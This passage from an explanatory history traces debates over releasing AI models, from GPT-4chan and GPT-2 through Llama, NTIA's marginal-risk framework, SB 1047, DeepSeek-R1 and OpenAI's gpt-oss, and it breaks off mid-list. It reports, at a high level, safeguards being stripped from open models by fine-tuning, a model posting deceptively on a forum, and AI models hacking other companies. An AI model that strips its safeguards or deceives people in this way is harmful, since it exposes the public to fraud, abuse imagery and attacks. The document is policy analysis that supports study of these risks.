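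Hugging Face changed its position several times within weeks. In *Decision to Post*, a discussion on the model's page, a user called KCramer asked why Kilcher had let the bots post unfiltered. The company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" in reply, but said the company had decided to keep the model up because it came with clear warnings and might be useful for research. After more complaints, the company rushed out a feature for restricting access, then disabled downloads altogether. In *Conditions for availability*, Kilcher, posting as ykilcher, offered to accept any warnings or registration rules. Hugging Face decided to block the model indefinitely because it could find no licence or access system that would ensure people used it only for research.

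By then other users had put copies on the Internet Archive. Someone else later published *GPT4chan* models on Hugging Face in *GPT4chan Series Release*. These models were trained on newer 4chan posts, excluding those from the Politically Incorrect board.

On 21 June two Stanford professors, Percy Liang and Rob Reich, circulated a statement titled "Condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan". By 5 July 360 people had signed it, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Miles Brundage, a co-author of OpenAI's GPT-2 study. The statement acknowledged that someone might have good reasons to train a model on toxic speech. It mainly objected to Kilcher's use of the model to post deceptively on a public forum, so signing it did not commit anyone to opposing open release. Joelle Pineau, a head of AI research at Meta, signed it a year before her company published Llama 2.

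Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* quoted Dustin Tran of Google Brain, who agreed with critics that the model should not be deployed without restrictions. But he thought that a letter against one independent researcher "smells of unnecessary pitchfork behaviour" and that there must be more civil and useful responses. Other defenders argued that the model could help combat hate speech.

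Reporters relied on the experts' criticism more directly than they had in 2019. One headline in Kurenkov's list quoted the charge that the project "breaches every principle of human research ethics". On 10 June, Fortune (2022) reported Delangue's disapproval and Kilcher's demand for evidence of harm. Outsiders gave the warning about GPT-4chan and its developer dismissed it, whereas GPT-2's developer had given the warning itself and outside researchers had questioned it.

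### What changed in publication norms

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 made it more acceptable for AI laboratories to release only part of a model or to delay its release. In 2019 the GROVER team shared its model with selected researchers first, Hugging Face held back some of its own models, and the Israeli company AI21 released only a smaller version of a text generator. OpenAI worked on publication norms with the Partnership on AI, an industry and nonprofit group, and in June it testified to Congress about synthetic media.

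These were voluntary practices among laboratories that knew each other, and they did not bind someone like Kilcher. The Stanford statement, issued three years after GPT-2, began by acknowledging that the AI community lacked norms for responsible development and deployment.

Staged release also works only if the developer can keep control of the weights between stages. Irene Solaiman, who had led the GPT-2 study, noted in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) that some experts still recommended the method. But in 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, and someone leaked the weights 12 days later, before their planned release. Solaiman thought research on a model's social effects generally takes weeks, months or even years.

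### Mythos and the return of the phrase

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access to only a few selected organisations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had co-written the GPT-2 announcement, and commentators immediately compared the two cases. The Decoder wrote that OpenAI had "declared" GPT-2 too dangerous to release and that Anthropic was doing the same with Mythos, this time with real evidence. Mythos had found thousands of vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers. A law journal column published by the law firm Paul, Weiss called Mythos "too powerful for public release".

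The education company DeepLearning.AI, in *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, described Anthropic's approach as "right out of OpenAI's early playbook", but allowed that the caution might be justified. The psychologist and AI critic Marcus was harsher in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*. When Anthropic later added guardrails and sold the model to the public, he wrote that the company had "played the media like a fiddle", and cited GPT-2 as an earlier case of the same routine. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, when Amodei defended Anthropic's record in October, he cited the four months for which the company had held Mythos back.

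The GPT-2 dispute is weak evidence that the Mythos warning was hype. OpenAI was forecasting misuse that it had not yet seen, while Anthropic could point to security holes. A few months' delay gives software makers time to fix some of them. The version of Mythos eventually sold to the public had added safeguards, so the sale doesn't show that the danger was invented.

Readers who see "too dangerous to release" in both stories could also easily miss that "release" meant different things. OpenAI eventually published GPT-2's weights, which it could not undo, while Anthropic only sold access to Mythos, which it could withdraw.

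By November 2026 journalists were using the phrase about models the public had never seen. On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most capable internal models. The employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. The Axios headline, which Parekh (2026) quotes in a newsletter on AI, used the words "too unsafe to release". Raw Story followed the same day with *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too dangerous'* (2026), whose full headline put "too dangerous to release" in quotation marks.

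## Meta's Llama models and the American policy response, 2023 to 2024

In February 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, offered a language model called LLaMA to approved researchers, and within days someone leaked the full model online. Two senators demanded an explanation for the leak, and President Biden later ordered a study of open models. In July 2024 the officials who conducted the study advised against restricting open models for the time being. Two months later California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill that many supporters of open models had opposed.

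### The leak and the senators' letter

As a compromise, Meta let researchers whose applications it approved download LLaMA's weights, including those of the largest version, which had 65 billion parameters. Each of them then held a complete copy, so one leak was enough to spread the model beyond the approved group. It soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users send pieces of a file directly to each other, so no single website can take it down.

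On 6 June 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the Democratic and Republican leaders of a Senate subcommittee on technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In their letter (US Senate, 2023), they called the leak of LLaMA regrettable but predictable, and wrote that Meta "appears to have failed to conduct any meaningful risk assessment". As an example, they said that ChatGPT refused to write a note pretending to be someone's son who needed money, while LLaMA wrote it. They feared that spammers and criminals would use the model for fraud, malware and worse.

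The senators also accepted much of the case for openness. They wrote that a larger community could find and fix flaws, and that leaving AI to a few companies could stifle competition. They asked Meta nine questions, including whether it had considered offering LLaMA through an API and whether it had any rule for deciding that a model was too capable to publish.

The letter's footnotes cite five press articles, a Europol report on ChatGPT and crime, and Meta's own documents. They don't cite a warning from any AI scientist, even though Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had left Google a month earlier to speak about AI's dangers and had received wide news coverage. The only AI scientist mentioned in the letter is Meta's Yann LeCun. The senators contrasted his view that open models were key to the company's commercial success with Meta's description of the release as a leak.

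Reporters had a documented influence on the senators in this case, but the senators misstated at least one statistic they cited. They wrote that pornographic deepfakes of real people feature women "96% of the time". In the headline they cite, 96% is the share of deepfake videos that are pornographic. The headline also dates from 2019, three years before the release of the image generator they were criticising.

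The press then framed the letter in opposite ways. MediaPost's *Senators Question Meta Over 'Unrestrained' AI Release* took its headline from the senators' complaint. VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak* presented the letter as a threat to open-source AI, attributing this view to experts including Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. In an excerpt that R Street republished, Thierer called the letter a "nasty gram" and said that officials and makers of closed software both find open source an easy target. He had some reason to worry. The day after the letter, *Hawley Announces Guiding Principles for Future AI Legislation*, from Senator Hawley's office, proposed requiring a licence for anyone developing generative AI, which a volunteer project would struggle to get.

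### Llama 2 and the protest at Meta's office

On 18 July 2023, six weeks after the letter, Meta released Llama 2, this time to the general public. It had trained a chat version to refuse harmful requests, and it published a long account of its safety tests. The letter probably didn't prompt those tests, because work on that scale takes months.

Researchers removed the safeguards from the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 for less than $200, according to an endnote in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on information policy, wrote the report on Biden's orders. The report also mentions a security company's finding that criminals had used Llama 2 to help steal employees' login details. The main text says that the model "may have helped" them, while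 an endnote says with more certainty that it "has already helped" them.

On 29 September 2023 a small group protested outside Meta's San Francisco office. Their organiser, Holly Elmore, accused the company of "irreversible proliferation", a phrase borrowed from arms control. The protest did not change Meta's policy, and Zuckerberg did not become noticeably more cautious about openness until 2025.

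### Hinton and Bengio against LeCun

Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and reporters often call them the "godfathers of AI". They disagreed in public about open models, which made the dispute easy to cover.

Hinton's early warnings were fairly mild. Tech Monitor reported his view that people were more likely to exploit language models if the code was freely available. He soon put it more memorably when, around the start of November 2023, he joked in an argument with LeCun on X, "Let's open source nuclear weapons too", which Benzinga used as its headline. In *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says*, Balakrishnan and McIntyre reported him saying that open-sourcing big models was "like being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", an electronics chain. By then Hinton thought companies had too much money at stake for anyone to slow AI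 down, but he still wanted a ban on open-source models. According to R&D World, he argued specifically against publishing the weights.

Bengio, who had signed the letter condemning GPT-4chan, made a similar case in testimony to Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee on 25 July 2023, a week after Llama 2 came out. He said that the harm an AI system can do depends partly on who has access to powerful systems and under what oversight, and he wanted governments to limit that access.

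LeCun thought the larger danger was that a few companies would control AI. In October 2023 he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would lead to this, and said that Hinton and Bengio were giving them ammunition. He also denied that current AI was close to threatening humanity. Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights* quotes LeCun as saying that "the future has to be open source". LeCun worked for the company with the most to gain from this position, though he had argued for open research long before Llama.

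On 31 October 2023 Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, published a "Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness", signed by LeCun, the AI researcher Andrew Ng and others. The signatories conceded that people could abuse open models, but said the same was true of closed ones and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They called it naive or even dangerous to think that only tight corporate control could protect society.

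David Evan Harris, who had worked on responsible AI at Meta, argued against open release in "Open-Source AI Is Uniquely Dangerous", a January 2024 article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. He preferred the word "unsecured" to "open-source" because anyone can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. He wanted developers to stop releasing such models until they met a list of safety requirements, and to be liable for misuse. Harris worried mostly about disinformation, deepfakes and help with weapons, which were more immediate harms than the AI takeover that concerned Hinton.

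### How well the nuclear comparison works

The comparison with nuclear weapons is a good answer to the claim that openness always improves security. People can fix a flaw they find in a web browser, but a nuclear bomb is dangerous when it works properly. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who had long argued for sharing culture and code online, told Transformer that the analogy with open-source software was "obviously fallacious" for this reason, since nobody tried to prevent nuclear war by handing out bombs. He thought current models were unlikely to pose a significant risk but future ones might. The comparison also fits because releasing a dangerous model, like spreading nuclear weapons, is hard to undo, and one reckless owner could be enough to cause a disaster.

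The bomb analogy fits less well in other ways. A bomb has almost no peaceful use, so society loses nothing by banning private ownership, while most people who download a model want to write code or summarise documents. A model also provides information and advice, so someone who wanted to make a pathogen would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, whereas a bomb from Radio Shack would be a finished weapon. In this respect, releasing a model is closer to publishing a weapon's design and providing a tutor to explain it. Computer hacking is an exception, because a capable model can carry out the attack itself, though few cyberattacks do nearly as much damage as a nuclear explosion.

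The comparison understates one of Hinton's worries. Governments limit the spread of nuclear weapons largely by controlling uranium and plutonium, which are hard to produce and hide. Anyone can copy a file of weights in a few hours at almost no cost, so a dangerous model would be harder to contain than a bomb. Easy copying also makes a national ban less useful, since a single permissive country could supply the whole world.

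Whether the comparison is reasonable depends mostly on which model it describes. It was far too strong for Llama 2, which could do little harm that a search engine couldn't, but it may be reasonable for a future system that can design weapons or run a large cyberattack on its own. Hinton said "big models" without saying how big, and a reader who saw only the headline would probably have thought of models already online.

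### Marginal risk in six steps

Some researchers thought this debate lacked a baseline. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging an open model by its marginal risk relative to both closed models and older technology. Some of its 25 authors had suggested this in an earlier policy brief, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises. The 25 came mostly from universities, but they included people at Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla's AI company, which all had an interest in openness.

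Their method has six steps:

1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Work out how large the risk already is without open models.
3. List the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk, since defences will adapt.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

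Suppose that fraudsters already send a million personalised scam emails a year, and that AI would let them send 500,000 more. If they could write 400,000 of those with a closed chatbot, an open model adds only 100,000. Spam filters that stop 90% of these would let 10,000 through, and filters that stop 95% would let 5,000 through. An analyst who stopped at 500,000 would therefore overstate the risk of the open model a hundredfold. The sixth step matters because each of these numbers is a guess, and if the filters fail against well-written emails, the final estimate will be far too low.

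Kapoor and colleagues used the steps to check seven earlier studies of how people might misuse open models, and found six of them incomplete. The cybersecurity analysis by Seger and colleagues, for example, did not cover the existing risk or give evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that an incomplete study could still be right, but was not enough on its own to show that open models add to the danger.

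They then worked through two harms themselves.

| Step | Finding security holes in software | Fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers, small groups or governments automate the search for flaws | Individuals or online groups make images of acquaintances or public figures |
| Existing risk | Attackers have long had automated tools for this | Photoshop and face-swapping software already exist, and one Telegram bot made more than 100,000 images |
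| Existing defences | Layered security, defenders' own scans, and rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms can take images down, but the software is already widespread |
| Evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with an open model | Vast numbers of images and real victims; non-experts can use models that others have fine-tuned on a specific person |
| Ease of defence | Defenders can use the same models and have better access to their own systems | Image models run on a phone, so only the specialised versions and the images themselves are realistic targets |
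| Main assumption | Defenders keep better tools, and attackers gain no dramatic advantage | People will go on misusing models that are already out |

They concluded that the marginal risk was low for the first harm and considerable for the second. NTIA agreed about the images and extended the finding to child sexual abuse material. It found that open models had increased the risk over both closed models and older tools. Making a realistic fake used to take a lot of time and skill with photo-editing software, but with an open model it takes only a set of pictures of the victim. The volume of material also threatened to overwhelm the police and the platforms' safety teams. But NTIA noted that someone had used a closed model to make the fake images of the singer Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024.

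This framework improved on weapons metaphors, but it has its own bias. It requires evidence of harm, and the best evidence about a model usually arrives after its release, when the model cannot be recalled. The paper acknowledged that the framework could not account for unforeseen risks and did not weigh risks against benefits. A footnote also excluded "speculative AI takeover scenarios". That limit was sensible for a paper about misuse, but it left out what Hinton feared most, so a finding of low marginal risk did not really address his concern.

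### How the evidence stands in 2026

The evidence about fake sexual images has held up. As Kapoor and colleagues expected, lawmakers have targeted the images rather than the models. Under the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, American platforms must remove intimate images, including those made with AI, within 48 hours of a victim's request. The comparison with closed models has changed, however. Around the start of 2026, users of the chatbot Grok, which runs on X, got it to undress women and children in photographs on a large scale. The company could restrict Grok afterwards, which nobody can do with a downloaded model, but a closed model protects people only if its owner chooses to restrict it.

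The judgment on security holes is out of date. By 2026 Anthropic's Mythos was finding them on a large scale, and open models were only months behind the best closed ones at hacking. These are test results and don't measure the damage criminals have done with open models. But the 2024 argument depended on defenders keeping better tools than attackers. Giving Mythos to selected organisations first was a way to preserve that advantage, and it works only until an open model catches up.

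The same has happened in biology. NTIA wrote in 2024 that no current model, open or closed, gave would-be weapon makers more help than the internet did. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each added protections to a new closed model because they could no longer rule out that it would help a novice make a biological weapon. The 2024 assessments may still have been correct at the time. Both described the models that existed then and stated that the answer could change.

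### What NTIA recommended

Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 told the Commerce Department to study what it called dual-use foundation models with widely available weights. These are large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health, for example by helping non-experts make weapons. NTIA, part of the department, asked for public comments in February 2024 and received 332.

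NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater for open models than for closed ones, greater than for other technologies such as search engines, and greater than the risk from open models already in circulation. The third condition makes sense for a regulator, because a ban can't recall old models. But it has the same weakness as OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, since each release raises the baseline for the next. NTIA recognized this problem and warned that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to publish another.

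NTIA's main recommendation was that the government should not restrict open weights "at this time". It found the evidence insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. A ban would also have cut off the research that could settle the question, and it might have pushed talent and investment abroad while other countries went on publishing models. Some commenters argued that a ban would violate the constitutional right to free speech.

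NTIA wanted the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a model crossed one. In an appendix's example about weapons, officials would ask how much education a person needs to make a weapon with a model's help, and how easily that person could buy the materials. If the person would still need a doctorate and heavily regulated materials, officials would do nothing. If the model could guide an average person, they would consider restricting such models even if the materials were heavily regulated.

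NTIA also wanted officials to track what it called the "policymaking runway", the time it takes open models to match a new ability in closed ones. Commenters' estimates ranged from about six months to a year and a half. This was probably the most useful idea in the report, because officials can look at closed models to see what open ones will soon be able to do. But this helps only if someone is ready to act when open models catch up, and NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor or respond to many of these risks.

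The executive order's definition was also awkward because it covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters, while the clearest harm came from much smaller ones. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which people used to make child abuse material, has 860 million parameters. NTIA also noted that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several tests, so a rule based on size would have covered the weaker model and missed the stronger one.

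Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. Part of the plan survived in practice, since the government's testing body, now called CAISI, still measures how far open models trail closed ones, as it did with GLM-5.2.

### Whose arguments reached the report

NTIA's 286 endnotes show whose arguments it used. Fifteen cite Kapoor and colleagues, and NTIA took its definition of marginal risk for society directly from their paper. Several cite Seger and colleagues, mainly on how easily people can remove safeguards. None of the endnotes names Hinton, Bengio, LeCun or Harris.

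Marginal risk also had other support. In a single endnote, NTIA quotes 17 comments in favour of using it, including those from Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla, GitHub and the US Chamber of Commerce. These opinions were not all independent, since some came from organisations that employed co-authors of the paper, and one came from Bommasani and other researchers. Companies that publish or host open models also had an obvious reason to like a test that puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. Their interest doesn't make the test a bad one, but it helps explain why it became standard so quickly.

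Other links are much harder to establish. The executive order came five months after the senators' letter and a month after the protest, but it mentions neither Llama nor any scientist, and its drafters would have known about the leak anyway. The Mozilla statement and Hinton's joke about nuclear weapons both came too late to affect it. One commenter in NTIA's endnotes calls open models "unsecured", Harris's preferred word, but other critics used it too. The famous scientists may still have influenced whether the government acted, by making AI risk a subject that a president had to address, but the endnotes show that less famous researchers had more influence on what it concluded.

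### SB 1047

The scientists took part directly in the fight over California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. In its final form, the bill covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to follow a safety plan, take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage, and be able to shut a model down completely.

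The shutdown rule alarmed supporters of open models, since no developer can switch off copies on other people's computers. They also feared that a developer would be liable for whatever strangers did after fine-tuning its model. In response, Wiener amended the bill so that the shutdown rule applied only to copies under the developer's control, and anyone who spent $10 million or more on fine-tuning a model would take over responsibility for the result. This is the clearest case in this period of arguments about openness changing a proposed law. The bill would not have covered any Llama model then available. Meta trained the largest, Llama 3.1, with about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, well under half the threshold.

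The amendments did not end the opposition. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in *Fortune* in August 2024 that the bill would still harm open-source development and academic research, because developers afraid of liability would publish less. Meta, LeCun and Ng opposed it too. Hinton, Bengio and Lessig signed a letter of support with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Li's concern was reasonable, since a company that might have to pay for a stranger's attack has less reason to publish weights. But the bill required only reasonable care, and it was meant to make developers more hesitant to publish a model that could help cause mass casualties.

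The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones could be just as dangerous, and he wanted rules based on empirical evidence. On the same day, he named Li as one of the experts who would help the state write better rules. He clearly valued her advice, but his veto message did not mention open models, so it does not show that her argument about open source decided the veto.

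## DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss and the turn to competition with China, 2025

On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that matched a leading OpenAI model and that anyone could download. American share prices fell sharply a week later, and much of the argument about open models shifted from what criminals might do with them to whether China was catching up. By the end of July, the Trump administration was promoting open models, just as Meta became more hesitant about them. OpenAI released its own open-weight model in August, after training a copy of it to be as dangerous as possible.

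### R1 and the fall in share prices

R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek (2025) wrote in its release notice that R1 performed on a par with OpenAI's o1 in mathematics, coding and reasoning. DeepSeek chose the MIT License, which lets people use, change and sell the model with almost no conditions. Unlike Meta with Llama 2, DeepSeek encouraged people to train other models on R1's outputs, and it published six smaller models distilled from R1.

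Investors took a week to react to DeepSeek-R1. By Monday 27 January, DeepSeek's chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's store, according to *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 1/27/2025* (O'Brien, 2025). *Tech stocks tank as Chinese AI competitor makes its debut* (Choe, 2025) reported that shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 16.9% that day and the S&P 500 index fell 1.5%. DeepSeek appeared to have built a competitive model with far fewer chips than its American rivals used, so investors wondered whether those rivals would keep buying so many.

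One day's trading is poor evidence of what investors think about openness, because R1 was cheap as well as open. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, studied 47 model releases from late 2022 to 2025, 23 of them open and 24 closed. He measured how US bond yields (the annual return investors get for lending) changed between 15 business days before each release and 15 after. Yields on 30-year government bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. The two movements roughly cancelled out when he pooled all the releases.

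In theory, long-term interest rates should rise if people expect AI to bring either enormous wealth or human extinction, since both give them less reason to save. By this theory, investors thought open releases made one of these extremes more likely and closed releases made them less likely, though it isn't possible to tell from yields which extreme they had in mind. Björkegren also offers more ordinary explanations. Open models let many more firms build their own AI systems, and those firms may borrow to do it, pushing rates up. The release dates may also have coincided with other economic news.

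The gap between open and closed releases held up in most of his checks, but the rise around open releases was harder to distinguish from the normal trend. He found no meaningful difference between Chinese open models and others, which counts against the idea that bond investors were reacting to China. The data were too noisy to show whether open releases depress American technology shares, so the fall in Nvidia's shares may have had little to do with R1's licence.

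### What the press led with

Ten articles published between 26 January and 24 February 2025 show some of the range of coverage. They come from two keyword searches, one for the fall in share prices and one for safety warnings in the Guardian. Because the searches favoured those subjects, the number of articles on each does not measure how common it was in the press as a whole.

Six of the ten led with markets or the cost of AI. They were Choe's and O'Brien's reports, Fortune's *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025), Axios' *Nvidia shares plunge as DeepSeek promises new AI path* (2025), DW's *Why is China's DeepSeek sending AI stocks spinning?* (2025) and Aspan's *US stock markets tumble as investors worry about DeepSeek* (2025). Some also opened with national rivalry. O'Brien mentioned competition between the United States and China in the first sentence, and Aspan began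 with China bursting Silicon Valley's "AI bubble".

An editorial in The Guardian (2025) led with the rivalry and warned that unregulated competition increases the risk of catastrophe. On 28 January the paper reported users' accounts of the DeepSeek chatbot censoring itself as they watched, and put the censorship in the headline (The Guardian, 2025). *Experts urge caution over use of Chinese AI DeepSeek* (The Guardian, 2025), published the same day, led with privacy and featured an Oxford professor's advice not to give the chatbot private data that might reach the Chinese state.

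The tenth article, *DeepSeek's hidden warning for AI safety* in Time (Perrigo, 2025), led with loss of control. It reported that an early version of R1 switched between languages while it reasoned. Researchers feared that later models might reason in ways people can't follow. A closed model could behave the same way, and outsiders knew about R1's language switching only because DeepSeek had described it in a technical report.

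None of the ten led with the danger that someone would misuse the downloaded weights, though more specialised commentary did raise it. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warned that users could alter the model's safety mechanisms as well as its functions.

The most quoted remark of the week came from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that started the space race in 1957. Monash Lens' *DeepSeek's AI*, a commentary on the coverage, warned that early metaphors like this can shape policy before anyone understands the technology. It cited Dolly the sheep, whose cloning in the 1990s led many countries to ban human cloning although nobody had shown that humans could be cloned.

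Viola Zhou, who covers Chinese technology for Rest of World, told the Columbia Journalism Review that DeepSeek's researchers seemed to regard R1 mainly as a scientific result to share with their peers, including American ones. She said Chinese executives avoid foreign reporters because they expect to be quoted in a story about China and the United States. This probably reinforced the geopolitical framing, since the people best placed to dispute it rarely spoke to the press.

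The first government responses addressed the privacy concerns in news stories more than the think tank's worry about safeguards. Global Democracy Coalition's *Why DeepSeek Is So Dangerous* lists moves to block the use of DeepSeek in Australia, Italy, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States, mostly in government. Blocking the app keeps officials' data off DeepSeek's servers but doesn't stop anyone from misusing the model's weights.

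### The US government embraces open models

The White House published its AI strategy, *America's AI Action Plan*, on 23 July 2025. The plan's official page begins, "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence." The section titled "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI", which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces in full, gives the usual practical reasons of independence from suppliers, privacy and research. It also gives a political reason, that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards, so the leading ones should reflect American values.

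The proposals were fairly modest. Officials would help create a market in which start-ups and academics could rent computing power without long contracts, and would widen researchers' access to companies' models and data. CAISI would check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. The White House let developers decide whether to publish weights. The plan's section on open models does not mention any risk in publishing them, although other parts of the plan deal with biosecurity and national security testing.

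AEI, a conservative think tank, called this one of the most striking departures from the Biden administration. The tone changed more than the policy, since NTIA had also advised against restricting open weights in 2024, though it wanted the government to watch for signs that restrictions were necessary. Under the new plan, NTIA's job was to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models.

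Competition with China became an argument for releasing models openly as well as for withholding them. Critics of open release had long argued that it helps rivals catch up, and some officials still thought so. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called the plan's support for open models unexpected for that reason. But after R1, China had strong open models, and withholding American weights could not stop other countries from using Chinese ones. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) noted that Chinese models appealed to countries that wanted more control than a contract with an American supplier would give, and interpreted the plan as an attempt to win those countries back.

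The section on open models doesn't mention DeepSeek, but R1 probably influenced it. Companies with an interest in openness quickly adopted the same language. In VentureBeat's *Why open-source AI became an American national priority*, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face presented open models as a key to winning the race.

### Zuckerberg's note on superintelligence

A week after the plan came out, Mark Zuckerberg published *Personal Superintelligence*, a short note about AI that surpasses people. He wanted to share its benefits as widely as possible but wrote that it would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In 2024 he had called open source "necessary for a positive AI future".

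Nolan (2025) put the new caution in a Fortune headline and suggested that Meta might be preparing to publish less. That was a fair reading, but the article made Zuckerberg's reasons look clearer than they were. Nolan listed among the risks that AI could become a force for "replacing large swaths of society". In Zuckerberg's note, that phrase comes later, in a passage about whether AI will empower people, and he never specifies the safety concerns that might make him withhold a model.

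The change was also less sudden than the headline implied. As Nolan reported, Zuckerberg had said on a podcast in 2024 that a large enough jump in AI's abilities might make open release unsafe. He had also said that Meta could release its models openly because it did not depend on selling access to them. If Meta came to depend on those sales, it would have a commercial reason for caution too, as OpenAI did when it kept GPT-4's details private.

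Zuckerberg defended open source again in an August 2026 essay and warned against concentrated control of AI. Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that Meta released an open model small enough to run on a personal computer the same day, and promised developers a way to use a more powerful one. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg about open source but said only Meta would gain if everyone used its systems. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute pointed out that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies, and asked why Meta thought it could control something much smarter.

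### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Developers of open models had usually measured safety by how often the released model refused harmful requests, which does little to show what an attacker could do after fine-tuning it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to find this out by doing the fine-tuning itself.

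The team trained one copy of the model to stop refusing requests. It then trained further versions to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and kept all of them private. It was imitating an attacker with real expertise and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

OpenAI compared the results with those of open models already available, including R1 and Kimi K2, an earlier model from the company that made Kimi K3. It also compared them with a fixed threshold that it calls "High" capability. In biology, a model reaches this threshold if it can give novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below the threshold, so it used o3 as a reference point.

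In OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss scored below o3 on all but one, where it scored one point higher. In tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3, and three to five points better than R1 with web browsing. It did no better than o3 at hacking, and none of the models could complete the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to what open models could do in biology but did not substantially advance the frontier. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

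The comparison probably exaggerated how far gpt-oss was ahead of other open models, because OpenAI did not give those models the same harmful training. But the team acknowledged that it may also have underestimated the danger in absolute terms, because its training data were limited and its tools were simple. Most of the tests measured related skills rather than an actual attack.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel wrote that the approach seemed sensible but objected that it relied on "a moving target" and on OpenAI's own rules, without outside oversight. As with GPT-2, each release raises the baseline for judging the next. They added that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks, without comparable tests.

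This is a good criticism of the comparison with other open models, but it applies less to the "High" threshold, which is fixed unless OpenAI changes it. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of small increases in capability could make open models dangerous, and said that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk. The difference between the two standards has since become more important. In July 2025 OpenAI began treating a closed system, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology. A year later CAISI rated the open model GLM-5.2 about equal in general ability to an OpenAI model released five months after ChatGPT Agent. If GLM-5.2's knowledge of biology kept pace with its general ability, a new open model could now appear to add little risk compared with other open models and still exceed OpenAI's threshold.

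### The split among safety researchers

In a talk published in November 2025, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025), Stephen Casper of MIT, who led the 2026 paper on managing the risks of open models, reported that a simple search of Hugging Face turned up about 7,000 models explicitly fine-tuned to lack safeguards. Such models are easy to find, but the count doesn't measure how many people use them or for what. Some have a defensible purpose. For example, the search company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer questions that DeepSeek had trained it to avoid.

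Casper's clearest evidence of harm was the Internet Watch Foundation's finding that people who make sexual images of children prefer open models because they can run them offline, without moderation. Most of the methods he described for making a finished model resist tampering failed within a couple of hundred steps of further training. Removing hazardous biology from the training data worked about ten times better. OpenAI had also cut some of the biology data for gpt-oss by about half and saw no substantial effect, so developers may need to remove much more.

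Yet Casper did not want to end open release, and said it was hard to overstate how much open models help by spreading power and enabling safety research. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, gave these benefits even more weight in his mid-2025 essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* He estimated that open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, but still thought that releasing them would probably do more good than harm.

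His argument has four main premises:

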